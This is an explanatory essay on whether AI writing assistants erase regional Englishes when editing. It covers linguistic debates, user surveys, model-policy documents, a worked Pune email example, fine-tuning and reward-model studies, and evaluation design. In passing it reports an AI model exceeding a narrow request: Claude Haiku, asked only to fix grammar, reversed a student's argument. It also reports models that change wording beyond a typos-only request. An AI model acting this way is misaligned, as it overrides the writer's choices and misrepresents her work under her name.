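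But the assistant often doesn't know who the reader is. An email from one office in Chennai to another will reach someone who finds "do the needful" normal. If the assistant assumes an American reader, or a professional reader from no particular country, it will edit the email for someone who won't be reading it.

The argument also treats misunderstanding and prejudice as the same problem. An American who has never seen "prepone" needs a different word. A recruiter who understands "kindly" but thinks less of an applicant for using it doesn't, and the edit only protects the applicant from prejudice. That protection may be worth having, and each applicant gains by switching. But if assistants make the change for everybody by default, recruiters will rarely see "kindly" in a good application, so anyone who still writes it will stand out more and may face a larger penalty.

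This is a reason to let an applicant decide whether to switch varieties, since she bears the risk and probably knows more about the recruiter than the assistant does.

### Quirk, Kachru and access to the standard

Linguists had much the same debate about schools. In 1990 the British grammarian Randolph Quirk argued in the magazine English Today that teachers in countries like India should teach the standard English of native speakers. He doubted the local varieties were settled enough to serve as models. He also thought tolerating lower standards would trap the least fortunate students in the worst jobs, however liberal the teachers' motives.

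Braj Kachru replied in the same magazine the following year, accusing Quirk of treating difference as deficiency and of ignoring how people in these countries use English. Indians mostly learn English from other Indians and use it with other Indians, rather than with native speakers.

American teachers have also argued over this. In 1974 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of college writing teachers, adopted a resolution affirming students' right to their own varieties of English. Lisa Delpit, a Black American educator, later warned that well-meaning teachers who avoided explicitly teaching standard English were withholding something Black children needed. She wanted schools to teach it but admit to pupils that its status comes from power, not linguistic superiority.

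Quirk and Delpit were both discussing teaching, and a student who learns the standard can use it again. If an assistant silently changes "prepone" to "move up", the writer gets one email in American English but learns nothing from the change. So the argument from access gives more support to an assistant that explains its changes than to one that makes them without comment. Kachru's argument depends on who is reading, so it is very strong for an email that stays in Pune and much weaker for one going to Ohio.

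### When is it worth asking?

Asking the writer seems to avoid the dispute, and there is some evidence that people want the choice. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about when a language model should write African American English. For each of several situations, participants could choose always standard English, always African American English, automatic detection of the user's variety, an option to switch, or no preference.

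Most answers favoured either standard English or the option to switch. Participants preferred standard English for email but were more willing to let the model detect their variety in text messages. Both questions were about autocomplete, where the model continues the user's writing, a task fairly close to editing.

These answers don't fully apply to India. Many Black Americans already switch to Standard American English at work, so a model that uses it in an email is doing what they would do. For a manager in Mumbai, Indian English is the formal variety, and "kindly" is part of it. The survey also had no question about whether a model should change words the user had already typed.

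Basing a default on such preferences raises another problem. Sandoval and colleagues note that Black Americans have good reason to avoid African American English outside personal settings, because people discriminate against those who use it. A preference for standard English in email may therefore be a sensible response to prejudice. An assistant should respect the preference when a person expresses it, but applying it to everyone would build the prejudice into the tool.

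Questions have drawbacks too. They take time, and if an assistant asks only when it spots regional usage, a user in Lagos will face a question about her English that a user in Boston never sees. Offering two versions has a similar problem if the assistant labels one "corrected". It is fairer to ask who will read the email, because that question makes sense for any user.

A rough calculation shows when a question is worth the trouble. Let p be the probability that the writer wants a phrase changed, K the cost to her if the assistant wrongly keeps it, and D the cost if the assistant wrongly deletes it. Keeping the phrase has an expected cost of pK, and changing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. If a question costs q and her answer settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

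$$q < \min\big(pK,\ (1-p)D\big)$$

Suppose a wrongly kept phrase costs her 5 minutes, a wrongly deleted one costs 10 because it is harder to notice, and a question costs 1. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them:

| Situation | p | Cost of keeping | Cost of changing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kindly", when she asks for typos only | 0.02 | 0.1 | 9.8 | Keep |
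| "Kindly", when she asks for a professional tone | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | Ask |
| "Prepone", when the reader is American | 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.5 | Change |

A note can demand less of the writer than a question. The assistant returns the edited email at once and adds a line such as "I kept 'kindly'; tell me if you'd like something less formal." The writer loses very little by ignoring it. The assistant can then save questions for cases where it can't produce a usable draft without the answer, or where one answer settles many edits, as "Who is this for?" often does.

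### Keeping a variety is not imitating it

An assistant can respect a writer's Indian English without writing in it. If her draft contains "do the needful", the model only has to leave the phrase alone, since she has already chosen it. Replying to her in Indian English is harder, because the model must decide which expressions are Indian and how often to use them, and it can easily produce a caricature.

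Fleisig and colleagues tested this with two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Native speakers of each of the ten varieties in their study rated the models' replies on five-point scales for nine qualities, including warmth, condescension and stereotyping. They rated 879 examples, with about 14 raters per variety on average.

When GPT-3.5 had no instruction about style, raters found its replies to messages in the other eight varieties 19 per cent more stereotyping, 25 per cent more demeaning and 15 per cent more condescending than its replies to messages in standard American and British English. They also rated its understanding of those messages 9 per cent lower. These are relative differences, so a 19 per cent rise from a rating of 2 would be about 0.4 of a point.

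Each variety had its own raters and its own messages, so some of these gaps may come from how each group used the rating scale or from what the messages were about. For example, the standard messages came from Reddit, while the Indian and Nigerian ones were personal letters. Raters also found the replies to the eight varieties 10 per cent more respectful, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that raters may associate standard English with respect.

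The comparison between ordinary and imitative replies is more reliable, because the same people rated both. When GPT-3.5 was told to match the style and tone of the message, its stereotyping ratings for the eight varieties rose by 10 per cent and its comprehension ratings fell by 6 per cent. GPT-4's imitative replies were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but their stereotyping ratings were another 14 per cent higher, which put them about a quarter above those for GPT-3.5's ordinary replies.

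GPT-4's imitations of American and British writers did even worse by this measure, with 39 per cent more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's, so the problem wasn't confined to regional English. Because Fleisig and colleagues didn't collect ordinary replies from GPT-4, they can't tell how much of the increase came from imitation and how much from the change of model.

The raters' comments were mixed. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was responding "like people like me", while another felt somewhat stereotyped. A Singaporean called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply "slightly cringeworthy". The researchers recruited them through Prolific, whose users were mostly in Europe and North America, so many of the raters probably lived away from the places where people use these varieties every day.

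Speakers of a variety may not want a chatbot to use it, even inoffensively. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 scripted conversations in areas such as healthcare, education and customer service. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's lines in African American English at three strengths. Twelve university students who regularly used that variety then rated the conversations.

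The Standard American English version did best on every quality, with the largest leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. The version with the strongest African American English did worst. In that version, the models respelled words to suggest pronunciation more than three times in an average turn. The researchers had asked for the speech of a middle-aged Black woman, but raters commented that most of the models sounded like a young man.

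The students may have rated the chatbot more harshly than they would have in a real conversation. Finch and colleagues rewrote only the chatbot's side, so the students saw it use African American English with someone who apparently wasn't using it. In a separate test with eight raters, chatbots with an African American voice did better. The best chatbot combined that voice with standard wording and outscored the fully standard chatbot on every quality.

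Better prompting can make the imitation more convincing. Sandoval and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral a few authentic examples and asked them to continue real interview transcripts and tweets. A separate group of 228 Black Americans, who didn't know which continuations came from a model, rated the models' African American English as authentic as the human baseline and didn't find it mocking or offensive. This result doesn't contradict Finch and colleagues', because people can find the language authentic without wanting a chatbot to use it.

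Even a perfect imitation of a writer's regional English would be out of place in editing. An edited email goes out under the writer's name, and if she never wrote "lah" or "do the needful", adding them gives her a manner she didn't choose. When an edit needs a new sentence, such as a closing line, the assistant should write it plainly, match the draft's spelling and formality, and add no regional expressions of its own.

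This also makes preservation easier than it sounds. A model that produces Pidgin when asked for Nigerian English can still copy a Nigerian writer's phrases, although telling a model to preserve regional expressions has so far only partly worked.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company intends its models to behave. Many of its instructions are "guidelines", which a user can override without saying so, through contextual cues or past conversations. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same reasoning, a draft full of Indian business phrases is evidence about how its writer wants to sound.

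OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. The new version has a subsection on using conversations and memories to work out what someone prefers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules about style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report that draws on the changelog, adds that style should now depend more on users' preferences. If a user in Chennai has restored "kindly" in three earlier emails, the assistant should stop removing it.

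Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that follows instructions only literally, and against one that "privately decides" what a user really wants. OpenAI's example is an angry email. The model may say that the user might later regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, a model editing regional English can mention that an American might not know "prepone", but it shouldn't conclude that the writer would rather sound American.

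OpenAI also tells its models to follow relevant social and professional norms. This is of limited help because norms differ between workplaces, and "kindly" can be standard in one office but slightly stiff in another. That makes "Make this more professional" a difficult request, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

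OpenAI defers to users because it values people's autonomy and doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey according to a view of what is good for society (*Our approach to the Model Spec*, March 2026). A model trained on that principle wouldn't protect Nigerian English by refusing to Americanise the Lagos applicant's letter.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude and is also used in training. Under it, Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, attend to unstated standards, and respect people's right to make their own decisions. If a user asked only for typos to be fixed, replacing "kindly" would be too liberal. It would be too literal to leave "prepone" in an email that the user wants ready for an American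 client.

These principles all favour making few changes when the request is narrow. None of them specifies a variety of English, so a model still has to work out whose unstated standards and professional norms apply, and it will probably fall back on habits it learned in training.

They also state aims, which the models do not always meet. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's caveat that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Claude can fall short of Anthropic's aims too. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku only to fix a student's grammar, it reversed the student's argument.

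### One email, four requests

Suppose Meera, who runs a packaging firm in Pune, pastes this draft into an assistant:

> Dear Sir,
>
> We can prepone the colour trials to 05/03 if you confirm today itself. The revised cost will be Rs 12 lakh. Kindly do the needful regarding teh purchase order and revert at the earliest. I am out of station from tommorow, so we can discuss about the programme on my return.
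>
> Regards,
> Meera

A lakh is 100,000, so the price is 1.2 million rupees. "Out of station" means out of town, and "today itself" stresses that she needs the answer today. The right edit depends on what she asks for:

| Request | Change | Mention in a note | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix typos | "teh", "tommorow" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Improve clarity | Typos; "05/03" to "5 March" | The email doesn't give the date of her return | What should the reader do about the purchase order? |
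| Make it professional | Typos; "discuss about" to "discuss" | The Indian business phrases are still there | Who is the reader, if there are signs that he is abroad? |
| Prepare it for a US client | Typos; the date; "prepone", "lakh", "revert", "out of station", "discuss about" | Spelling, "kindly", the deadline | What should the client do about the purchase order? |

**Fix typos.** This instruction covers two words. "Discuss about" may be an error or Indian usage, depending on whom you ask, but it isn't a typo, so the assistant should leave it alone and doesn't need to ask the writer about it.

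**Improve clarity.** The assistant has to consider what is clear to the particular reader. A price in lakh suggests that this one is Indian, and he will understand "prepone" and "out of station" immediately. He may not understand "do the needful regarding the purchase order", since Meera could want him to issue it, sign it or amend it. Changing the phrase to "take the necessary action" would remove the Indian wording without making the request clearer. Only Meera knows which action she means, so the assistant should ask her. It can safely change "05/03" to "5 March" in an Indian email, where the day comes first, but it should point out the change because a mistake about a date could be expensive.

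**Make it professional.** This email is already professional by the standards of many Indian offices, so it needs fewer changes than the request suggests. The assistant can correct "discuss about", which usage guides warn against, and tell Meera why. It should keep "kindly", because deference to a customer is part of the formality she asked for. She may have wanted a brisker corporate style, and a short note saying that the assistant kept the Indian phrases would let her say so. If the conversation suggested a foreign buyer, the assistant should first ask who the buyer is, because the answer would affect half the email.

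**Prepare it for a US client.** Meera has now named the reader, so the assistant needs no further permission to change whatever would mislead or puzzle an American. The most urgent change is the date, because an American will read 05/03 as May 3 and expect the trials two months late. "Revert" suggests going back to an earlier state, and few Americans know "lakh" or "prepone".

"Kindly" and "colour" are different, because any American will understand them. A firm in London wouldn't normally change its spelling for a customer in New York, and a firm in Pune has no more reason to. Some exporters do prefer to match their customers, so the assistant should offer American spelling in its note. It still needs to ask about the purchase order, as it did when she wanted more clarity.

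If Meera answers that the client, Ms Carter, has to sign the order, the result could be:

> Dear Ms Carter,
>
> We can move the colour trials up to March 5 if you confirm today. The revised cost will be 1.2 million rupees. Kindly sign the purchase order and reply at the earliest. I will be out of town from tomorrow, so we can discuss the programme on my return.
>
> Regards,
> Meera

The note underneath should also warn Meera about "today". Midnight in Pune is half past one in the afternoon in New York, so if she needs the confirmation before then, she should give Ms Carter a specific time and time zone.

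## Can settings or further training make a model keep a variety?

An assistant that takes "prepone" for a mistake may correct it even when Meera asks it to fix only typos. Telling a model to preserve regional phrases has only partly worked, and constrained decoding, which forces a model to keep listed phrases, protects only those phrases. A more reliable fix probably requires a model that can tell regional English from mistakes.

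### Recognising a variety

Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, tested whether models can name the variety they are reading. They produced conversations between a user and an assistant in nine parallel versions: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. The versions have the same content, so a mention of Lagos can't give the Nigerian one away. The researchers made them in four steps:

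1. Language models proposed differences from American spelling and vocabulary. The differences in grammar came from eWAVE, an atlas of 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties of English.
2. Linguists and other native speakers rated how common each feature is in their country. For grammar, they also said whether an assistant should use the feature or only understand it.
3. Language models wrote conversations in American English around words that vary between countries.
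4. The models converted each conversation into the other varieties, using the commoner features more often, and a further check reversed changes that the ratings didn't support.

Other native speakers then compared the results for six varieties with those of an earlier method, Trans-EnV, and preferred the new conversations about 99 per cent of the time. However, Trans-EnV was a weak comparison because it produced phrases such as "goodest bet".

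The researchers tested 17 models on the benchmark's roughly 54,000 conversations. Short conversations often fit several varieties, and any of those counted as correct. Even the best model chose a correct variety about 70 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B scored about 33 per cent, while always answering "British" would have scored 31. Models tended to label Canadian and Philippine English as American, and Indian, Irish and Scottish English as British. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified Canadian English 33 per cent of the time and called it American almost as often. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

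A model that mistook Meera's email for British English would have good reason to keep "colour" but not "prepone". Identifying a variety is harder than leaving it alone, though, since a careful editor can see that "prepone" is a real word without knowing which country it comes from.

Fine-tuning on up to 365,000 examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the shortest conversations from about 30 to 90 per cent. The same rules had generated the training and test conversations, so the researchers also tested the model on real language from the International Corpus of English, mostly transcribed speech, after removing texts with obvious local references. Average accuracy on six varieties rose from 39 to 58 per cent, with Indian English rising from 44 to 90 per cent and Nigerian English from 27 to 55. The researchers had also removed texts without regional markers, so a formal letter with few such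 markers would probably be harder.

A model that recognises a variety won't necessarily act on it. In a second task, which also involved no editing, models had to pick the reply that suited the user's variety. Training Qwen3-8B only to name varieties made it about 11 percentage points worse at picking replies, whereas training it to pick replies made it better at naming varieties.

### Settings and stored preferences

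A language setting lets the user name the variety, so the software doesn't have to guess. Grammarly offers American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian English, and says it adjusts for differences in spelling, grammar and punctuation. It doesn't mention vocabulary or politeness, so the Indian setting may not protect "do the needful". There is no Nigerian or Singaporean option, and a writer in Lagos would have to choose British English, which at least gets the spelling right. On business accounts, an administrator can choose the variety for groups of staff, so a head office in Chicago could impose American English on its Pune branch.

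Hemingway Editor takes the variety of English from the user's browser and applies it to its AI features too, according to its *How to set your preferred English dialect*. The options include Indian and South African English. But a Singaporean whose browser came set to American English will get American edits until she notices and changes the setting.

ChatGPT users can store a preference as a custom instruction, which the model receives with each request. In *Recommendation*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone suggests this to a user tired of asking for British English every time. It saves typing, but the model may not follow the instruction. Large models told to use British English still gave many answers that looked American. No published experiment appears to have measured how well any of these settings preserve regional phrases.

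### Fine-tuning on regional text

Navneet and colleagues propose fine-tuning models on Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian text. The closest experiment is *DiaLLM*, by Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), a separate project from DialectLLM. They continued the original training of three small open models, using about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties. They then fine-tuned the models on answers that software had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

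Preference training came last, in three versions. For DPO, the converted answer was the winner and the standard one the loser. The other two versions, GRPO and GSPO, are forms of reinforcement learning, and both used the reward

$$R = 0.8\,D + 0.2\,M$$

where D rises with the number of regional grammatical features that a classifier detects, and M measures how well the answer keeps the meaning of an example answer.

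Two people familiar with each variety judged the answers from one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out ties, they found the version fine-tuned on Indian English more Indian than an ordinary assistant version in 84 per cent of comparisons. But when they chose the most regional answer from the three kinds of preference training, they picked GRPO's least often, even though it had the highest feature scores. A model can therefore score well on features without sounding Indian. There were only 50 judgments per comparison, so the ranking is tentative.

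The judges said which answers sounded more regional, not which they would want. One of the Indian-trained models wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating", which many educated Indians would find mocking in a chatbot. Painter and colleagues took their reward features from eWAVE, and the native speakers in the DialectLLM study said assistants should avoid as many as 90 per cent of eWAVE's features, depending on the variety. The conversion software, Multi-VALUE, also makes plain mistakes. In an Australian example that Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues reproduce, it turns "That sounds like an exciting adventure!" into "That sound an exciting adventure!"

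Their own data show how to reduce the risk of caricature. Native speakers compared assistant replies containing only the approved grammar with replies containing everything a user might say. They preferred the replies with only the approved grammar in 81 per cent of pairs and the others in 4 per cent. For Indian English the figures were 53 and 6 per cent, with no clear preference in the rest.

Some fine-tuning aims only to improve a model's understanding of a variety. *Harnessing Test-time Adaptation for NLU tasks Involving Dialects of English* (2025) describes a way to adjust a model to Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean English while it is in use, and reports gains on language-understanding tests but not on writing. Fine-tuning an editor would require different data, pairing drafts by Indian or Nigerian writers with versions in which someone has corrected only the errors. No published experiment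 appears to have tried this.

### Changing what the reward model learns

Reward models judge answers less accurately after software converts the answers into African American English, and Yang concludes that the models' preferences between varieties are too unstable to correct gaps left by earlier training. One possible remedy is to convert both answers in a pair into Indian English and keep the judges' original choice, so that the reward model has to pick the better answer whatever variety it is in.

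Another is to pair an edit that says "kindly" with an identical one that says "please", and label them a tie. If a tie counts as half a vote each way, and Δ is the gap between the two scores, training reduces

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is smallest when Δ is zero. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses ties to stop reward models from rewarding features such as bullet points for their own sake. It puts two answers under a question that neither addresses and labels them equal. Both remedies appear to be untested for regional English.

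Equal scores wouldn't bring "kindly" back, though, if the starting model already favours "please". To preserve the writer's word, the reward has to be higher for whichever of the two she used in her draft.

Kou and colleagues tried something similar with replies to users of African American English and Singlish. They skipped the reward model and used DPO, with pairs that taught three preferences:

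- For a Singlish user, a reply with up to about as much Singlish as the request beats a standard reply.
- The same reply also beats one with Singlish in every sentence.
- For a user of standard English, a standard reply beats a heavily Singlish one.

The pairs for African American English worked the same way. Together the new pairs made up a third of the preference data for OLMo 2 1B. The score rose by 0.173 on features that the training had not covered, on a scale where 1 means that replies differ as much as the requests do. Pairs teaching only the first preference raised the score by 0.201, but the Singlish replies then used the trained features ten times as densely as the user did, and regional grammar appeared in replies to people who wrote standard English.

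The full set of pairs avoided both problems but still failed three of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. The model used some regional features even when users asked for standard English, and its replies to African American English used such features at only 17 per cent of the user's density. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain was just 0.017. The method might work better for editing, since keeping words already in a draft should be easier than producing new ones in the right amount, but nobody seems to have tested that.

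### Reward models for a country or a person

A developer could also train a separate reward model for each country. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this with PRISM ratings from seven countries, among them Australia, South Africa and Mexico but not India, Nigeria or Singapore. They began with a general reward model and kept only the pairs on which a country's raters disagreed with it. They then gave each pair the weight

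$$W = \min\left(e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/T},\ 1\right)$$

where y₁ is the answer the raters preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, r is the general model's score and T sets how steeply the weight falls.

The smaller of the two general models predicted the raters' choices 58.6 per cent of the time on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on each country's ratings raised this to 62.1 per cent, and the tuned version of the new method reached 63.4 per cent. Accuracy for Australia rose less than a percentage point above the general model's, and accuracy for South Africa barely rose.

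The weighting is meant to discount careless or extreme ratings, but it could work against regional English. Suppose Indian raters choose "kindly" and the general model scores "please" higher by 0.5. With T at 1, the pair gets a weight of 0.61. If the gap is 2, the weight falls to 0.14, so training corrects the model least where its bias is strongest.

Ratings from a country may also contain little information about its English. PRISM mostly records reactions to opinions. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models towards the values of five countries, including India and Zimbabwe, and cut the error in matching national value profiles by up to 27.7 per cent. They had language models write all the training text in English, specifically to keep out differences of language. A model trained this way could express more typically Indian values and still delete "kindly"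 when editing Indian English.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) might offer a better source of data for an Indian reward model. Its dataset has more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. The paper also found that no training method could effectively steer a model towards a chosen value when the researchers sampled the candidate answers in the usual way. Training worked once they used a sampling method that made the answers differ more.

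Any national model also treats a country as having one English. For Nigerian English, the DialectLLM researchers took more care than most by recruiting Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa annotators, but they settled disagreements by majority vote, so a usage that only Hausa speakers recognised would have been outvoted.

Personal reward models avoid this by using the writer's own prose as the standard. *PersRM-R1* (2025) describes one that scores how closely an answer matches the style of a few writing samples. Given three of Meera's old emails, it might give a higher score to an edit with "kindly", but it might also learn to favor misspellings such as "tommorow". Good results on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) wouldn't show whether such a model protects her English, because that benchmark tests whether answers meet a user's stated needs and is designed so that models can't use style as a shortcut.

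### Letting writers judge edits of their own work

The most direct evidence would come from writers choosing between edits of their own emails, because they know who the reader is and whether they intended to write "kindly". The edits would have to differ in regional phrasing, and the screen would have to highlight the differences.

Ordinary use already produces some of this evidence. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes PRELUDE, a 2024 framework in which a model observes how someone revises its drafts and tries to write later drafts that need fewer changes. If Meera changes "please" back to "kindly", a model can be trained to imitate her version or to prefer it to the original, and the amount she changed can serve as a penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses how to combine these three signals. Neither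 paper appears to have tested regional English. A missing edit is also hard to interpret, since a writer who leaves "please" in place may not have noticed it.

### Guessing where a writer comes from

Training a model to recognise regional English also trains it to identify where writers are from. After the researchers removed texts with obvious local references, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B identified nine in ten of the remaining Indian texts. Painter and colleagues warn that people could misuse such models to infer a writer's region or background. A recruiter's software could sort applicants by origin even if their names and addresses were hidden.

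Guessing a writer's variety in order to preserve it can also go wrong. The same model labelled 59 per cent of the Irish texts Scottish, often because of the word "wee", which people in both countries use. An assistant that tried to restore Scottish spellings or phrases to those texts would make an Irish writer's English more Scottish. A setting for the writer's variety avoids the guess. So does training that rewards a model for keeping the acceptable phrases in a draft, without identifying the writer's country.

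## How can one test whether a model makes Englishes more alike?

Academic English was probably becoming more uniform before ChatGPT's release, so comparing older texts with newer ones can't isolate a model's effect. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, a classifier correctly guessed researchers' first languages from 73 per cent of abstracts published up to 2015, 65 per cent of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025. A better test is to have the model edit drafts and compare each draft with its edited version.

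### Choosing the drafts

The researcher needs to know who wrote each draft and what kind of text it is, because a blog post from Lagos and a lawyer's letter from Ohio differ in more than their variety of English.

The International Corpus of English, or ICE, is the best documented source. Each country's corpus has 500 texts of about 2,000 words, 300 of them speech and 200 writing. The project's *Design of ICE Corpora* limits contributors to adults educated in English who were born in the country or moved there young. Only 15 of the 500 texts are business letters, but each text can combine several short ones. VARIENG's *Basic structure*, a guide from a research unit at the University of Helsinki, counts 198 business letters in the British corpus. These letters average about 150 words, a good length for an email.

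ICE's main weakness for this purpose is its age. The British texts date from 1990–1992, while the Nigerian team worked from 2007 to 2013 (VARIENG, *International Corpus of English*), so differences between the two corpora may partly reflect the arrival of email. Anyone can also download the Nigerian texts (SourceForge, *ice nigeria*), so a model may have been trained on them.

The Corpus of Global Web-based English, or GloWbE, is much larger. Davies and Fuchs (2015) describe in *Expanding horizons in the study of World Englishes* how they gathered 1.9 billion words from websites in 20 countries. About 60 per cent of the words came from blogs. India supplied 96 million words, and Nigeria and Singapore about 43 million each. The pages date from 2012 or earlier, so they contain no chatbot writing.

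However, GloWbE labels each website by country, which may not tell us where the writer is from. Davies and Fuchs relied on Google to assign the countries. They found no mistakes when they checked hundreds of sites, but an American living in Bangalore could still have written a post on an Indian site. *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora* (2024) notes that another web corpus also includes recent immigrants as well as long-term locals.

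The downloadable version of GloWbE also replaces ten words in every 200 with @ signs for copyright reasons, according to Kielipankki, the Language Bank of Finland. A model might fill in the gaps or comment on them, so GloWbE is a poor source of drafts. It is better for finding phrases typical of a country, since Davies and Fuchs estimate that an expression that occurs 1,000 times in GloWbE might occur only six or seven times in all of ICE.

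Newly collected emails would be the best drafts, but they take the most work. The researcher could ask office workers in Pune, Lagos, Singapore, Leeds and Ohio to write to the same imaginary supplier about the same late delivery, without using AI. The emails would then match in topic and register, and the writers could say which phrases they chose deliberately. But people may write more carefully than usual when they know a linguist will read their emails, and some will already have picked up habits from chatbots. The researcher could check for both problems by comparing the new emails with real ones from before 2022, if the writers and their employers agreed to share them.

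Whatever the source, researchers should sample drafts at random instead of looking for regional phrases, as Navneet and colleagues did. In a text chosen for its regional phrases, an edit can easily remove one but is unlikely to add one, so the count will tend to fall.

### Regional English made by rule

Software can produce the same text in several varieties, which would save the work of matching drafts. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, wrote a program that converts Standard American English into any of 50 varieties, using 189 of the grammatical features in the eWAVE atlas. It works as follows:

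1. Software labels each word's part of speech and its role in the sentence.
2. The program looks up which features eWAVE lists for the chosen variety.
3. Where the sentence has room for a feature, the program applies it every time if eWAVE rates it obligatory, 60 per cent of the time if it is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30 per cent of the time if it is rare.

One rule for colloquial Singapore English rewrites passives that name the doer. It keeps the subject, adds "give", and puts the doer before the plain form of the verb, so "Ravi was scolded by his boss" becomes "Ravi give his boss scold".

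Ziems and colleagues had native speakers check the results. Each of the 92 rules with enough examples to judge was right more than 80 per cent of the time. But whole questions converted into Indian English were right only 66 per cent of the time, because each contained many changes. If a sentence has five changes, each right 92 per cent of the time, all five will be right only 0.92⁵, or 66 per cent, of the time. A model that repairs the faulty changes would appear to be erasing Indian English.

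Multi-VALUE also does not change vocabulary, so it never produces "prepone" or "do the needful". Its features come from linguists' interviews with speakers, which are a poor guide to how people write business letters. Some eWAVE entries are also too general. Oh and colleagues, who built DialectLLM, point out that one entry covers every plural form of "you", so software may write "y'all" for a country where people say "youse".

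Every converted text also started out as American English, so if a model undoes the conversion, the result looks exactly like Americanisation. Converted text can still help test one feature at a time, once speakers have checked it, but the main test needs drafts that people in each country wrote.

### Controls, requests and repeats

The test needs American drafts for comparison, since they contain nothing to Americanise. It also needs British drafts, because removing Indian phrases could bring a text closer to British English as well as to American English.

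Human editors should also revise some of the drafts, since any competent editing may make texts more alike. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study of student essays, the students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 on a Jensen-Shannon measure of how much word frequencies changed, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48. For emails, the best comparison would be with editors from the writer's own country who receive the same request as the model.

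The researcher should fix the requests in advance and avoid words that Americans and Britons spell differently. A reasonable set would be:

- "Correct only the errors in this email."
- "Make this email clearer."
- "Make this email more professional."
- "Make this email more professional, but keep my regional expressions."
- "Rewrite this email for an American reader."

The last request, which explicitly asks the model to write for an American, tests the measures. A measure of Americanisation that doesn't rise in response isn't working.

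Each model should edit each draft several times under each request, because its output varies. Navneet and colleagues made one edit per combination with a fixed random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. This lets others reproduce the edit, but it doesn't show whether the model would have kept "kindly" with another seed. Because even settings meant to remove the randomness may not do so, Han (2026) took the middle result of three runs in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, a study of Korean dialects.

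To isolate the effect of preference training, a researcher should run the test on the same model before and after that training. Base models need a few worked examples of editing, so if any are tested, every version should get the same examples. These should come from editors in several countries so that the models don't learn an American style from them.

Simple technical mistakes can spoil such comparisons. Han's original baseline came from a different model family and stored its numbers less precisely, so the two models differed in more than their training. Later, the server ignored the fine-tuned weights without warning, which Han noticed because the supposedly different models gave identical probabilities.

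### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Marker retention, such as the Identity Erasure Rate | Loss of listed phrases | Phrases not on the list, and any American forms added |
| Classifier score, such as DiAlign | The variety a text most resembles | A style that fits none of the labels |
| Distance between corpora, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance | How far apart two groups' writing is | Which group moved, and whether the cause was topic |
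| Variance within a group | Whether writers in one country sound more alike | A shift that moves everybody equally |
| Reward gap | Which wording a reward model favours | What the finished assistant writes |
| Blind judgments by speakers | Whether people notice and mind the change | Small shifts that appear only across many texts |

Marker counts are especially misleading when the list of markers also helped to build the system being tested. Han trained models on Korean dialect text generated by rule-based software. For one model, the rules could use every dialect form on a list. For another, Han withheld a fifth of the forms, then scored both models on the withheld forms. The first model achieved 91.8 per cent of the improvement that real dialect text would have given, and the second only 8.1 per cent. Yet the second was slightly better at understanding dialect, identifying regions and matching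 human-written dialect. The first model's high marker score mostly reflected which forms the rules had supplied.

The same could happen with an assistant trained to preserve "kindly" and "do the needful" and then tested on those phrases. The researcher should set aside part of the marker list before training and score only on that part. Researchers should similarly check reward gaps on human-written pairs as well as any converted ones, as Mire and colleagues did.

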